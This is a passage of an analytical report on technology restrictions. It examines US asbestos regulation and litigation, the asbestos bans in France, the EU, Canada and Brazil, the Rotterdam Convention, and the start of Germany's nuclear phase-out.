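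The 2030 date looks doubtful. An FAA fuel specialist estimates that distribution alone would take 18 to 24 months to set up, so even if a fuel were approved in 2027, setting up distribution would take much of the time left. The supply of tetraethyl lead may run out at about the same time. The trade site JustHelicopters reports that Innospec, now the world's only maker of the additive, plans to stop production in 2028 or 2029 and expects its stock to last until around 2030.

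## Asbestos in the United States

Federal rules played a large part in ending the use of leaded gasoline, but the US asbestos market collapsed before any general ban was in force. Consumption fell by about 97 percent between 1973 and 1994, and the government's only attempt at a general ban in that period failed in court in 1991. The current ban dates from 2024, when only one industry still used the raw fibre.

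### What asbestos was good for

Asbestos is a group of silicate minerals that form bundles of long, thin fibres. The most widely used type is chrysotile, or white asbestos. The fibres are cheap, strong and flexible enough to spin and weave. They resist fire, corrosion and wear, and they insulate against heat and electricity. In *Asbestos and the Future of Mass Torts*, the economist Michelle White lists products that contained asbestos, including wallboard, roofing, flooring, water pipes, ship insulation, car parts, hair dryers and children's toys.

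According to the US Geological Survey (USGS), Americans used about 20,400 metric tons of asbestos in 1900, 153,000 in 1920 and 660,000 in 1950. Consumption peaked at 803,000 tons in 1973. USGS's *Worldwide asbestos supply and consumption trends from 1900 to 2000* (2003) puts total US consumption at about 31.5 million tons.

In *Asbestos*, written for the same agency, Flanagan (2026) estimates that annual consumption had fallen to about 50 tons by 2025, or 1/16,000 of the peak. The last US mine closed in 2002. But the mineral is not obsolete, as the world still used about 930,000 tons in 2025, much of it in building materials in Asia.

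### How doctors linked it to disease

Inhaling asbestos fibres can cause asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs that makes breathing harder and can be fatal. It can also cause lung cancer and mesothelioma, a quickly fatal cancer of the lining around the chest and abdomen. Diagnosis usually comes 20 to 40 years after exposure.

British doctors named and described asbestosis in the 1920s. Around the same time, insurers in the United States and Canada stopped selling life insurance to asbestos workers. Evidence of cancer among American asbestos workers began to emerge in the 1930s. By the 1960s, according to *Unreasonable Risk* (Rothschild, 2023), scientists widely agreed that asbestos caused cancer as well as asbestosis.

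A well-known study tracked deaths among 370 insulation workers who had been union members in 1942. Of these workers, 113 died between 1963 and 1968, compared with about 60 expected at normal death rates. Lung cancer killed 28, when two or three such deaths were expected. Asbestosis and mesothelioma killed another 28, when none were expected.

Mesothelioma is very rare without asbestos exposure, which made its cause much easier to prove. The American Academy of Actuaries (2003) called it "a signature disease of asbestos" and put US deaths from it at about 2,000 a year. Lung cancer is harder to attribute to asbestos because smoking also causes it, so researchers have to compare death rates in exposed and unexposed groups. Estimates of total deaths from asbestos therefore vary widely. Rothschild cites a low estimate of 300,000 American deaths over the twentieth century and a more recent one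 of over 40,000 a year. The recent estimate includes lung and ovarian cancers, so it is less certain than the count of mesothelioma deaths.

For decades this evidence did little to reduce use. By White's figures, US consumption grew sevenfold between 1932 and 1951, after doctors had described asbestosis. One reason was that producers concealed the danger. In the 1930s the major producers commissioned research that showed it, then kept the results secret. Johns-Manville, the largest US producer, gave its workers medical examinations but did not tell those who had asbestosis. Producers also benefited because most of the people harmed by one year's sales would not fall ill until decades later. Some public rules increased exposure. Building codes, for example, required asbestos insulation in the ventilation systems of commercial buildings, and the insulation shed fibres into the air as it aged.

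### The ban of 1989

In 1976 Congress passed the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA), which let EPA restrict a chemical already on the market if it posed an "unreasonable risk". EPA chose asbestos as its test case. The agency announced its plans in 1979, had a panel review more than a hundred studies, and issued its final rule in July 1989.

The rule banned most asbestos products in three stages. The bans were to take effect in August 1990 for flooring, roofing felt, clothing and any new uses, in August 1993 for most brakes and similar friction products, and in August 1996 for replacement brakes, cement pipe, shingles and most other remaining products. EPA estimated that the rule would cost $450–800 million and prevent 202 deaths, or 148 after discounting, which gives less weight to later benefits. Using the discounted figure, the cost was roughly $3.0–5.4 million per death prevented.

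Manufacturers sued, and in October 1991 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, threw out the rule in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*. The decision relied mainly on the phrase "least burdensome" in TSCA, which told EPA to control an unreasonable risk with the least burdensome requirements that would give adequate protection. The act then listed the options, from a total ban down through limits on quantities or particular uses to warning labels and record-keeping.

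The judges held that EPA had to consider the options on this list in order, starting with the mildest, and work out the costs and benefits of each. It could impose a ban only if it showed that every milder option would leave too much risk. But EPA had compared only two situations, no further regulation under TSCA and no asbestos manufacturing at all. It reasoned that it did not need to analyse anything in between because no level of exposure was free of risk. The judges replied that Congress had not asked for zero risk, and that completely banning almost any product would make the world safer.

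The judges also objected to the cost of each life saved. The table gives EPA's own estimates for five product groups, as the judges presented them.

| Product | Deaths avoided over 13 years | Cost, $ millions | Cost per death avoided, $ millions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cement pipe | about 3 | 128–227 | 43–76 |
| Shingles | 0.32 | 23–34 | 72–106 |
| Coatings | 3.33 | 46–181 | 14–54 |
| Paper products | 0.60 | 4–5 | 7–8 |
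| Gaskets | 32 | 207–263 | 6–8 |

In a footnote, the judges pointed out that swallowed toothpicks would kill more than a dozen Americans over the same 13 years. That was more than twice as many deaths as EPA expected to prevent by banning asbestos pipe, shingles and roof coatings, at a cost of about $250 million.

The most expensive items were a small part of the rule. Nearly three-quarters of the expected benefits came from brakes and other friction products, where the cost per life saved was much lower. The judges called this EPA's most impressive work and wrote that they would have been tempted to uphold it if only those figures had been in dispute. But EPA had not studied whether asbestos-free replacement brakes would work safely in cars designed for asbestos ones, even though engineers it hired had raised the question. Nearly all new vehicles already had asbestos-free disk brakes. A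 ban covering only new vehicles would have had a better chance in court, though EPA would still have had to consider milder measures first.

EPA also had not properly compared asbestos with its substitutes. The most likely substitute for asbestos pipe was PVC, which is made from vinyl chloride, another carcinogen. EPA conceded that producing the two kinds of pipe might pose similar cancer risks. The court did not require EPA to test every possible substitute, but it did require the agency to respond when manufacturers presented credible evidence that a substitute was dangerous.

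The estimates of cost per life saved were also unreliable, with errors in both directions. EPA counted benefits only up to the year 2000 and treated later ones as an unquantified extra. This understated the benefits, since a 20-year-old starting work in 1991 could have kept breathing asbestos for more than thirty years after 2000. But EPA also discounted each death from the year of exposure rather than the year of illness. At its rate of 3 percent, a death thirty years away counts for about 41 percent of an immediate one, so correcting this mistake would have made the ban look considerably worse.

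Many people concluded from the ruling that if EPA could not ban asbestos under TSCA, it could not ban any chemical. Rothschild disputes this, arguing from EPA's archives that the agency could have justified the ban on cost-benefit grounds with information it already had, if it had put numbers on more of the health benefits. EPA had also spent years arguing with the White House budget office over whether it or the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplaces, should handle asbestos. If Rothschild is right, the ban failed largely because of mistakes that EPA could have corrected. But EPA did not appeal to the Supreme Court or issue a revised ban, and it did not try to ban another existing chemical under TSCA until Congress changed the law.

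The court upheld parts of the rule, letting EPA ban future uses of asbestos and products that had already left the US market. It later clarified that a product had left the market only if nobody was making, importing or processing it on July 12, 1989. The ban therefore survived only for products that no company was earning money from.

The contrast with leaded gasoline suggests that the legal standard, rather than the strength of the health evidence, decided these cases. When a court upheld EPA's lead limits in 1976, the evidence of harm at low exposures was still disputed, but the Clean Air Act let the agency act on a significant risk. By 1991 nobody seriously doubted that asbestos killed people, but EPA lost because TSCA also required it to show that no restriction short of a ban would give adequate protection.

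### Lawsuits against the manufacturers

The manufacturers won in 1991, but they had been losing other cases for almost twenty years. Most sick asbestos workers could not sue their employers, because many states had set up workers' compensation funds in the 1930s that paid injured workers but barred such suits. Asbestos producers supported the funds while lobbying for low payments and strict rules on who qualified. Because the diseases took so long to appear, many workers had left their jobs or missed a deadline before they knew they were ill.

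The funds protected a company only against lawsuits by its own employees, however. Insulation installers and shipyard workers could sue the manufacturers of the products they used, but for a long time they had to prove negligence, which was difficult. In the 1960s courts began to apply strict liability instead, which requires a manufacturer to pay if its product was unreasonably dangerous or came without adequate warning, even if nobody can show that the company was careless. *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), brought by an insulation worker, was the first case in which a user of asbestos products won damages from the large manufacturers at trial. About 25,000 more lawsuits followed over the next ten years.

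Lawyers then obtained evidence that the major producers had known of the danger for decades. Juries often responded by awarding punitive damages, which insurance frequently does not cover. About one in six damage awards in asbestos trials between 1987 and 2002 included punitive damages. Many companies settled rather than risk a trial. But settlements also made cases cheaper for the lawyers who brought them, so these lawyers sought more clients.

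Lawyers X-rayed large numbers of workers and filed claims for anyone with scarring or thickening of the lungs or their lining. White cites estimates that between two-thirds and nine-tenths of claimants had no impairment. In one Mississippi trial, a jury awarded $48 million to 12 people chosen from a group of 1,738, including $2 million or more to some who had no detectable disease. The judge then threatened to let the same jury decide the remaining claims unless the companies settled them.

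The best-known totals come from RAND's *Asbestos Litigation Costs, Compensation, and Alternatives* (Carroll, Hensler et al., 2005). Through 2002, about 730,000 people had filed claims against at least 8,400 companies and other organisations, and businesses and insurers had spent more than $70 billion. Claimants received about 42 cents of each dollar, an average of roughly $40,000 each. The rest went to legal costs on both sides.

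At least 73 companies facing substantial numbers of asbestos claims had filed for bankruptcy by mid-2004. White counts 85 bankruptcies caused by asbestos liabilities. Most of these companies kept operating and set up trusts to pay claims, but the trusts paid only a fraction of each claim's agreed value. Lawyers therefore turned to companies that were still solvent, which in many states could have to pay the shares of bankrupt defendants. They eventually pursued the baby food company Gerber and the publisher Dow Jones because their buildings had contained asbestos.

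Forecasters in the early 2000s expected the total bill for harm from asbestos to reach $200–275 billion, or about $6,000–9,000 for each ton the country ever used. Imported fibre cost about $2,600 a ton in 2022. This comparison is rough because it mixes dollars from different years, but it suggests that the harm cost far more than the material. For most of the twentieth century, workers and their families bore nearly all of that cost.

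### Lawsuits, workplace limits and substitutes

It is hard to say how much of the decline the lawsuits caused. OSHA began regulating asbestos in 1971, the *Borel* ruling came in 1973, and consumption peaked the same year. White acknowledges that this timing makes it hard to draw conclusions about the early 1970s.

Even so, White thinks liability mattered more than regulation, partly because the early workplace limits were weak. In 1971 OSHA allowed 12 fibres per cubic centimetre of air, which it soon reduced to 5 and then, in 1976, to 2. At the 2-fibre limit, a worker could still breathe in about 10 million fibres in an eight-hour day. When studies showed that this limit was too weak to prevent asbestosis, OSHA took years to respond. In the late 1970s the Consumer Product Safety Commission persuaded manufacturers to take asbestos out of hair dryers and toys, but the Reagan administration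 halted such efforts in the 1980s. White also points to Europe, where few injured workers won compensation and asbestos consumption fell more slowly until governments began to ban it.

Most of the litigation payments, and many of the bankruptcies, came too late to have caused the decline in asbestos use. Companies and insurers had spent about $1 billion on asbestos litigation by 1982 and $54 billion by 2001, but US consumption had already fallen sharply by the late 1970s and was only about 25,000 tons by 1994. If lawsuits drove manufacturers away from asbestos in the 1970s, it must have been mainly because they feared future claims, which is plausible since every ton they sold could produce new claimants decades later. Lawsuits probably became a weaker deterrent as claims spread to companies with little responsibility for the harm. Carroll and colleagues note that businesses have no reason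 to change their behaviour if they think it has little effect on whether they lose in court.

Regulation probably mattered more than the early limits suggest. By 1991 OSHA had cut its limit to 0.2 fibres per cubic centimetre, one-sixtieth of the 1971 level. EPA had also been preparing a ban since 1979, so for more than a decade any company planning a new asbestos product had to consider that it might soon be outlawed.

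Substitutes help to explain how far asbestos consumption fell, but not when the decline began. Manufacturers had known of safer materials for many uses since the 1930s but had kept buying asbestos. Once it became a legal risk, they could switch to materials such as glass, steel or cellulose fibres. EARTH Magazine's *Mineral Resource of the Month* gives mineral wool insulation as another example. Asbestos use lasted longer where it was harder to replace. EPA had exempted rocket engines and battery separators from the 1989 ban for lack of substitutes, and chlorine producers were still using asbestos in 2025.

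Asbestos use in the United States probably fell because liability and regulation together made the material too expensive to sell, and because customers could switch to substitutes without much difficulty. This counts somewhat against the demand-pull argument, although a lawsuit is not a restriction in the sense used here. Much of the demand had depended on a low price that did not include the cost of the disease asbestos caused. Once manufacturers expected to pay for that harm, they had much less reason to defend their product.

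### The 2016 amendment of TSCA

After the 1991 ruling, members of Congress and environmental groups tried for years to strengthen TSCA. They succeeded only once the chemical industry also wanted a new law. By the 2010s, states had more than 1,100 laws on chemical harms. Manufacturers could not easily make a different product for each state, so they often had to follow the strictest rules everywhere. They therefore asked Congress for uniform federal rules.

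Under the resulting 2016 compromise, EPA may no longer consider cost when deciding whether a chemical poses an unreasonable risk, though it must still consider it when choosing how to restrict the chemical. Congress also removed the words "least burdensome", so EPA no longer has to reject every milder option before imposing a ban. In return, Democrats agreed that federal decisions would override more state laws.

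Rothschild thinks the Democrats made a bad deal by giving up state protections to solve a problem that had not defeated the 1989 ban, while EPA still struggles to quantify health harms. But the change in wording does seem to have mattered, because EPA's failure to consider milder options was one of the judges' two main objections to the ban in 1991.

### The 2024 chrysotile rule

In 2019 the EPA barred companies from restarting any abandoned use of asbestos until the agency had reviewed it. In March 2024 it banned the remaining uses. By then the only US buyers of raw asbestos were chlorine producers, although companies also imported some brakes and gaskets that contained it. *Asbestos* (Flanagan, 2025) describes how the 2024 rule treats each use.

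| Use of chrysotile | When it must end |
|---|---|
| Imports of raw fibre for chlorine plants | May 28, 2024 |
| Replacement vehicle brakes, oilfield brake blocks and gaskets other than sheet gaskets | 6 months after the rule took effect |
| Most sheet gaskets | 2 years after the rule took effect |
| Sheet gaskets for making titanium dioxide or processing nuclear material | 5 years after the rule took effect |
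| Diaphragms in chlorine plants | 2029 for most plants, 2036 for the last |
| Sheet gaskets for nuclear waste at the Savannah River Site | End of 2037 |

EPA gave the chlorine industry more time to stop using asbestos than any other private user. Chlorine plants run an electric current through salt water, which produces chlorine at one electrode and sodium hydroxide at the other. In some plants, a porous asbestos diaphragm keeps the two products from reacting with each other. Plants can use a synthetic membrane instead, but only after they are converted. Eight plants still used asbestos when EPA issued the rule, and the agency expected six of them to convert within five years. Since the import ban, the plants have relied on stockpiled asbestos.

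This long schedule resembles that of the leaded gasoline phase-out, and it may protect the rule in a similar way. In 1982, large refiners that had invested in making unleaded fuel had a reason to oppose repeal. A chlorine company that has paid to convert its plants will likewise have little to gain from going back to asbestos, and some reason to object if competitors avoid the same expense.

The rule is still weak evidence against the demand-pull argument. US asbestos consumption had fallen to about 110 tons by 2024, so the commercial stakes were tiny compared with those of 1989. The ban has survived so far, but it is too recent to count as a restriction that held.

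### Challenges to the rule in 2025 and 2026

The first serious threat came from EPA itself in June 2025, under the second Trump administration. The agency told the court hearing the lawsuits against the rule that parts of it might have gone "beyond what is necessary". It suggested that workplace protections might be enough, and planned to spend about 30 months rewriting the rule. *Trump administration pulls back plan to rewrite asbestos ban* (Phillis and St. John, 2025) reports that EPA dropped the plan in early July, after asbestos opponents protested, and promised to defend the ban. It left open only whether more workers needed temporary protection while replacing asbestos gaskets.

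Linda Reinstein, the head of the Asbestos Disease Awareness Organization, suspected that EPA had not liked the public reaction. The episode looks like the reversal on lead in 1981–82, when an administration committed to deregulation also backed down in the face of public opposition. But EPA did not cite the outcry as its reason, so this explanation remains a guess.

The lawsuits went ahead in the Fifth Circuit, which had decided *Borel* and struck down the 1989 ban. Chemical industry associations wanted the court to cancel the parts of the rule that affected chlorine and chemical production. The United Steelworkers union wanted temporary protections for more workers. Public health groups and firefighters' unions argued that EPA should have banned more types and uses of asbestos.

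On November 19, 2026, the Fifth Circuit dismissed all of these challenges. Its decision, *Texas Chemistry Council v. EPA* (2026), concerned only standing, the requirement that anyone who sues must show a real injury that the court could remedy. EPA had not raised the issue, but the judges brought it up themselves a few days before the hearing and refused to accept the evidence the parties submitted afterwards.

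Gelman (2026), in *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands*, explains how each group failed to establish standing. The industry associations wrote about one sentence on the issue and did not show which affected companies were their members when they sued. The union described thousands of workers at risk but named none of them, and it raised standing only in a footnote. The public health groups and firefighters filed evidence on time, but the judges found their claims of increased risk too vague. The chemical company Olin, which the rule regulates directly, could probably have established standing, but it withdrew from the case in May 2026.

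The ban therefore remains in force, but the judges did not decide whether it was lawful. It survived because its opponents did not provide enough evidence that they had standing to sue, and a challenger with better evidence might have won. The groups that lost can still seek a rehearing or Supreme Court review.

Two months earlier, a different panel of the same court had ruled against EPA on the merits of a similar 2024 rule, which covered the solvent methylene chloride. The rule banned 40 of the solvent's 53 uses and allowed the other 13 under strict controls, according to *Methylene Chloride Ruling Limits EPA Rule* (Jones, 2026). On September 15, 2026, the judges threw out the entire rule, along with EPA's finding that the solvent posed an unreasonable risk. They found legal errors and a lack of substantial evidence, according to *Appellate Court Grants Industry Petitioners’ Petition for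 Review* (Bergeson, 2026).

EPA's 1989 asbestos ban had also failed for lack of substantial evidence, and the 2016 amendment kept the requirement for such evidence. The judges in the asbestos case mentioned the methylene chloride ruling in a footnote but declined to discuss how it might affect future challenges. If EPA revises the asbestos rule or bans more types of asbestos, it may have to defend its evidence in the same court.

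## Asbestos bans in Europe, Canada and Brazil

France banned chrysotile asbestos in 1997, when its factories were still using tens of thousands of tons a year to make cement sheets, pipes and other products. Canada, a major supplier, then asked the World Trade Organization (WTO) to overturn the ban. By the time the United States banned chrysotile in 2024, only a few chlorine plants there still bought the raw fibre, so the French ban is a better test of whether a restriction can hold despite strong demand. Canada and Brazil mined asbestos themselves, and their governments protected the industry for longer.

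### France's ban and the WTO ruling

From the late 1970s, French policy rested on "controlled use", the idea that people can work with asbestos safely if employers keep the dust below a legal limit. A standing committee of manufacturers, unions, scientists and civil servants promoted this policy from 1982 until the mid-1990s. French demand stayed high for longer than British or American demand. According to *Asbestos Consumption and Malignant Mesothelioma Mortality Trends in the Major User Countries*, France used only 5 percent less asbestos in 1973–1992 than in the previous twenty years, while British use fell by 56 percent and American use by 58 percent.

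In the mid-1990s, staff at the Jussieu university campus in Paris, which was full of asbestos insulation, campaigned for a ban. The government asked INSERM, the national medical research institute, to review the evidence. INSERM's experts reported in July 1996 that all types of asbestos cause cancer. They estimated that asbestos would kill about 1,950 people in France that year, 750 from mesothelioma and 1,200 from lung cancer. Within days the government announced a ban, which took effect on January 1, 1997, with temporary exceptions for products that had no safer substitute.

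The INSERM report clearly set the timing of the ban, but it is less clear that it changed many minds, since the link with cancer was already well established. It added a national death toll from a public body that the industry did not control, and the campaign had already made asbestos a political problem. Several neighbouring countries had already banned asbestos, so French manufacturers could see that substitutes worked.

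Canada began its WTO case in May 1998, according to InforMEA's *European Communities — Measures Affecting Asbestos and Products Containing Asbestos* (2001). Trade rules forbid countries from treating imports worse than "like" domestic products. Canada argued that its chrysotile was like the cellulose, glass and synthetic PVA fibres that French firms used instead. It also argued that controlled use would protect people enough without a ban. In September 2000 a WTO panel agreed that the fibres were alike and that France had discriminated against Canadian chrysotile. But the panel allowed the ban under an exception for measures necessary to protect human life or health, and Canada appealed.

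The appeal ruling, the WTO's *European Communities* (2001), let the ban stand and went further than the panel. The judges held that the panel should have considered health when it compared the fibres, because a material that causes cancer differs physically from one that does not, and the difference matters to buyers. Canada had not shown that the fibres were alike, so it had not proved discrimination.

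The judges also agreed that the ban was necessary. Under WTO rules, each country chooses its own level of health protection, and a measure can be necessary if no milder, reasonably available measure would achieve that level. France had chosen to stop the spread of asbestos disease altogether. Controlled use could not do that, partly because plumbers, electricians and other building workers often cut into asbestos without knowing it is there. The campaigner Kazan-Allen stresses in *WTO Upholds French Ban on Chrysotile* that the judges confirmed there was no safe threshold for chrysotile.

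Unlike the US court that struck down EPA's ban in 1991, the WTO judges let France aim for zero risk and did not require it to quantify the danger. The health evidence was much the same in both cases, so the legal standard again seems to have decided the outcome. The ruling also made it harder for exporters to challenge other WTO members' bans.

### The European Union's deadline

In July 1999, while Canada's case was still pending, the European Union told all its members to ban chrysotile by January 1, 2005. It had already banned the other types of asbestos. Germany, Italy and several other members had national bans by then, so the long deadline mainly helped countries that still had an asbestos-cement industry, such as Spain, Portugal and Greece.

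The directive allowed two main uses to continue. Asbestos products already in place could stay until the end of their service life, and existing chlorine plants could keep using asbestos diaphragms until the diaphragms wore out or a suitable substitute became available. A 2016 amendment set July 2025 as the final date for the diaphragms. The chlorine industry also got extra time in the United States.

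Asbestos bans seem to have sped up a decline in use that had already begun. Nishikawa, Takahashi and colleagues (2008), in *Recent Mortality from Pleural Mesothelioma, Historical Patterns of Asbestos Use*, studied 31 countries and found that those with bans cut asbestos use about twice as fast as those without. Governments may find it easier to ban a material once its market is shrinking, so the bans probably do not explain the whole difference.

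The French and EU bans count as restrictions that held. Both have lasted more than twenty years, and France's survived a determined legal challenge. Demand also persists elsewhere, as builders still buy asbestos roofing because it is cheap. However, European manufacturers switched to other fibres long ago, so the pressure to bring asbestos back is now weak.

### Canada as an exporter

Canada sold most of its asbestos abroad, so foreign bans threatened its industry more than a domestic ban did. Its mines, most of them in Quebec, produced 1.5 million tons in 1970, about 300,000 tons in 2000 and nothing after 2011, when the last two closed. These figures are from *Trends and the Economic Effect of Asbestos Bans* (Allen, Baez and colleagues, 2018).

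For decades Canadian governments defended the asbestos trade. Federal and provincial governments funded an institute that promoted controlled use of asbestos abroad. Canada also fought the French ban and opposed international controls on chrysotile. Insurance Journal (2011) reported that it was among the countries that blocked such controls in June 2011.

In June 2012 Quebec's Liberal government offered a C$58 million loan to reopen the Jeffrey mine, in a town then named Asbestos. The Parti Québécois promised to cancel the loan, won the provincial election in September and withdrew it, saying it would use the money to bring other industries to the region. That same month the federal government promised the region up to C$50 million for the same purpose and said it would stop opposing international controls on chrysotile asbestos. Christian Paradis, the minister who announced this, represented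 a mining district. He argued that Canada could hardly keep defending chrysotile abroad when Quebec was about to stop mining it.

Canada's federal ban on asbestos took effect on December 30, 2018. It allows chlorine plants to use asbestos until the end of 2029 and allows companies to extract magnesium from old mine waste.

The compensation probably did not win the industry's consent, since the mines had closed before either government offered money for new industries, and the ban came six years later. The money may have made it easier for local politicians to accept that the mines would not reopen. But the Jeffrey mine would have struggled to find private lenders either way, which is presumably why it needed a public loan. In 2012 Quebec's voters were deciding whether to revive a failed industry, which was a much easier choice than whether to close a profitable one.

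Canada's support for its asbestos industry is some evidence for the demand-pull argument, since commercial interests shaped national policy for decades. But that support could not replace the customers lost as more countries banned asbestos or stopped buying it, and Canadian producers were left with less business to protect.

### What bans did to national economies

Firms that oppose a ban often warn of economic damage. Allen and colleagues looked for such damage after the bans that countries had actually imposed. They used a difference-in-differences method, which compares how growth changed in countries that introduced a ban with how it changed over the same period in countries that did not. Their model was:

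growth in country *i* in year *t* = country effect + year effect + β₁ × ban + β₂ × control + error

The country effect absorbs lasting differences between countries, such as one economy always growing faster than another. The year effect absorbs shocks that hit every country, such as a world recession. The ban variable is 1 in years when a country has a ban and 0 otherwise, so β₁ measures the change in growth associated with a ban. Two other versions of the model also controlled for how much asbestos the country used or produced.

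None of the three versions showed a statistically significant effect on growth. In the main one, β₁ was −0.012 (p = 0.30), an estimated loss of 1.2 percentage points of growth a year if the study recorded growth as a fraction, which seems likely. The p-value implies a margin of error of roughly 2.3 points either way, so the true effect could be anything from a loss of about 3.5 points to a gain of about 1.1. A loss of even one point would be very serious for any economy.

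So the study does not show that bans are harmless. Asbestos was too small a part of most economies for the study to detect an effect of a plausible size. In Italy, for example, the whole mining and utilities sector made up only 3 percent of output before the ban. Allen and colleagues acknowledge this problem and warn that large losses in particular towns may not show up in national figures. The industry's small size is a better reason than the study's findings to doubt that a ban would damage a national economy.

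They also looked at the two Quebec regions that lost their mines in 2011.

| Region | Employed before closure | Employed after closure |
|---|---|---|
| Estrie | 156,000 | 147,000 |
| Chaudière-Appalaches | 226,000 | about 219,000 |

The rest of Quebec saw no similar drop, and both regions recovered within two years. But the mines can't account for most of the roughly 16,000 lost jobs, since supporters of the Jeffrey loan expected the reopened mine to employ only a little over 400 people. The study also didn't examine why employment recovered, so it offers no evidence that the public money worked. Some people may also have moved away.

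It also found that, among the 49 countries that had used the most asbestos, those whose use peaked later gave it up faster. Britain's use peaked in 1960 and took 25 years to fall to a quarter of that level. Hungary's peaked in 1980 and took 14 years, and Chile's peaked in 1995 and took four. The pattern persisted when the analysis included countries whose use had not yet fallen that far. A likely reason is that latecomers could buy substitutes that others had already developed.

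### Brazil's ban and the Goiás mine

Brazil was one of the world's ten largest users of asbestos in 2013 and had a large mine at Minaçu, in the state of Goiás. A 1995 federal law allowed controlled use of chrysotile asbestos. In November 2017 the Supreme Court effectively banned asbestos nationwide by declaring that law unconstitutional, on the grounds that it violated the rights to health and a protected environment.

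Brazil's ban stopped mining only briefly. According to Flanagan, an injunction let the only producer carry on until February 2019, when production ceased. That July, the state of Goiás passed a law that allowed mining again as long as the company exported everything it produced. The news site Brasil de Fato reported that Eternit, which owns the mine through its subsidiary Sama, relied on this law when it announced that it would process 24,000 tons it had in stock. Eternit announced a return to mining in 2021.

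An association of labour prosecutors challenged the state law, but the case took years. In 2022 another high court ordered Sama to stop mining. The newspaper O Popular reports that Supreme Court justice Alexandre de Moraes suspended that order until his court ruled on the law. In February 2023 the Supreme Court confirmed its 2017 ban, but the mine kept operating. A second Goiás law, passed in August 2024, gave the company five years to close. The five years would start only once the company and the state agreed on a closure plan, and Flanagan found that they had not done so by the end of September 2025.

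Brazil exported about 167,000 tons of asbestos in 2024, seven years after the ban was supposed to have ended mining. The American chlorine industry bought all its imported asbestos from Brazil in the last years before the US banned imports.

On September 18, 2026, the Supreme Court struck down the 2019 state law, according to *STF decide pelo fim do amianto no Brasil* (Malheiros, 2026). The vote was unanimous. *STF anula lei de Goiás que autorizava extração de amianto crisotila* (Levi, 2026) reports that some justices wanted to delay the effects of the decision but fell short of the eight votes they needed. Mining for export is now illegal, as is domestic use, and the five-year timetable of 2024 seems unlikely to survive. But the mine came back after the 2017 ruling, so it may not have closed for good.

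Brazil's ban on the domestic use of asbestos has survived so far, in what had been a large market. The ban on mining failed for years, though not permanently, because foreign buyers still wanted the fibre and a state government was willing to protect a local employer. The delay was also valuable, since at recent Russian prices of about $490 a ton, the 150,000 tons that Brazil produced in 2025 would be worth about $74 million.

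### The remaining market

World asbestos production peaked in 1980 at about 4.8 million tons, when 20 countries mined it and 90 used it. In 2025 it was about 960,000 tons, a fifth of the peak. Russia produced 310,000 tons, China and Kazakhstan 250,000 each, and Brazil most of the rest. Known reserves would last about 150 years at this rate, so supply does not limit production.

Part of the demand moved to Asia as Western countries gave up asbestos, similar to the earlier shift in demand for leaded gasoline. China used 161 percent more asbestos in 1993–2012 than in the previous twenty years, India 127 percent more and Thailand 64 percent more. But the new buyers replaced only part of the lost market, and world asbestos consumption has more than halved since 2000.

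At Russian prices, the world's asbestos output is now worth less than half a billion dollars a year. *A Peek behind Russia’s Asbestos Curtain* (2026), by IBAS, a group that campaigns for a worldwide ban, puts those prices at $480–500 a ton between 2022 and 2025. Allen and colleagues cite estimates of $2.4–3.9 billion a year for the health care costs of asbestos disease. Those costs come mostly from the much larger quantities used decades ago, so they do not measure the harm from today's sales. But even spread over the 4.8 million tons of the peak year, they come to $500–800 a ton, at least as much as the fibre now costs.

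### The Rotterdam Convention

This small industry has still blocked international controls for almost twenty years. The Rotterdam Convention, a treaty with 167 parties, covers trade in hazardous chemicals but does not ban them. When the parties add a chemical to its main list, each country decides whether to accept imports of it, and exporters must respect that decision. The treaty has no trade measures comparable to those that backed the international agreement on CFCs.

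The list already includes the other commercial types of asbestos, which hardly anyone still sells. In 2006 the parties agreed that chrysotile also met all the criteria, but adding it requires consensus, so a single objection can block it. Canada, Ukraine, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Vietnam objected in 2011. Canada was no longer among the opponents at the 2013 meeting. The Irish Times' *Alarm as some nations block move on asbestos* lists the opponents there as Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Ukraine, Zimbabwe, India and Vietnam. The opposition therefore includes not just exporters but also large buyers, India and Vietnam, whose builders want cheap roofing.

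Opponents have a much easier task under a consensus rule than Canada had at the WTO, where it had to persuade judges that the French ban broke the rules. In 2023, supporters of stronger controls tried to get around the consensus rule by proposing a separate list for chemicals that a few countries had blocked. The list would have bound only the countries that accepted it. The proposal narrowly missed the three-quarters majority needed to amend the treaty.

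At the 2025 meeting in Geneva, six countries opposed listing chrysotile, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 28 April* (2025). Kazakhstan also proposed letting the parties drop any item they had failed to settle after three meetings, which could have removed chrysotile from the agenda, but withdrew the proposal after a debate. The parties did end another long deadlock at the same meeting, when they listed a form of the pesticide fenthion that had been on the agenda for ten years, once nobody objected any more. They will take up chrysotile again at their next meeting, which the Bulletin says is tentatively due in Panama City in April 2027.

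## Germany's nuclear exit

Germany closed its last three nuclear power plants on April 15, 2023. German reactors had not harmed people on the scale that leaded gasoline and asbestos had before governments banned them, and they were very profitable for most of the dispute over their future. Their closure therefore tests whether a restriction on a valuable technology can last without strong health evidence. It also shows the uses and limits of compensation, because German courts made the state pay the operators for only some of their losses.

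### What the reactors were worth

Nuclear power supplied about 30 percent of Germany's electricity in 2000 and about 22 percent in 2010, when the country had 17 reactors. Reactors are expensive to build but relatively cheap to run. Once the owner has written off the construction cost, much of the revenue from a reactor's electricity is profit.

German politicians and analysts often put the profit of a fully depreciated reactor at about €1 million a day. A large reactor produces about 30,000 megawatt-hours a day, so the estimate implies a margin of about €33 per megawatt-hour. This is plausible, since wholesale electricity sold for roughly €45 per megawatt-hour in 2010. At €1 million a day each, 17 reactors would have earned about €6 billion a year.

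This money went to E.ON, RWE, EnBW and the Swedish state-owned utility Vattenfall. AI Impacts' doubt about who could have captured the value of nuclear power hardly applies here, because these companies already owned the plants and knew how much the plants earned.

### The agreement of 2000–2002

The coalition of Social Democrats and Greens that took office in 1998 wanted to end nuclear power. Forcing the plants to close by law could have led to years of lawsuits, so Chancellor Gerhard Schröder's government negotiated with the operators. The two sides reached a deal in June 2000 and, according to Money.pl's *Niemcy popełniły błąd* (2026), formally agreed to it on June 11, 2001. Parliament made it law in April 2002.

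The law gave each reactor a fixed amount of electricity it could still produce, counted from January 1, 2000. Negotiators based these amounts on a working life of about 32 years. They totaled roughly 2,600 terawatt-hours, about 15 years of output at the 2000 rate. A reactor that used up its amount had to close. The law also banned building new nuclear power plants.

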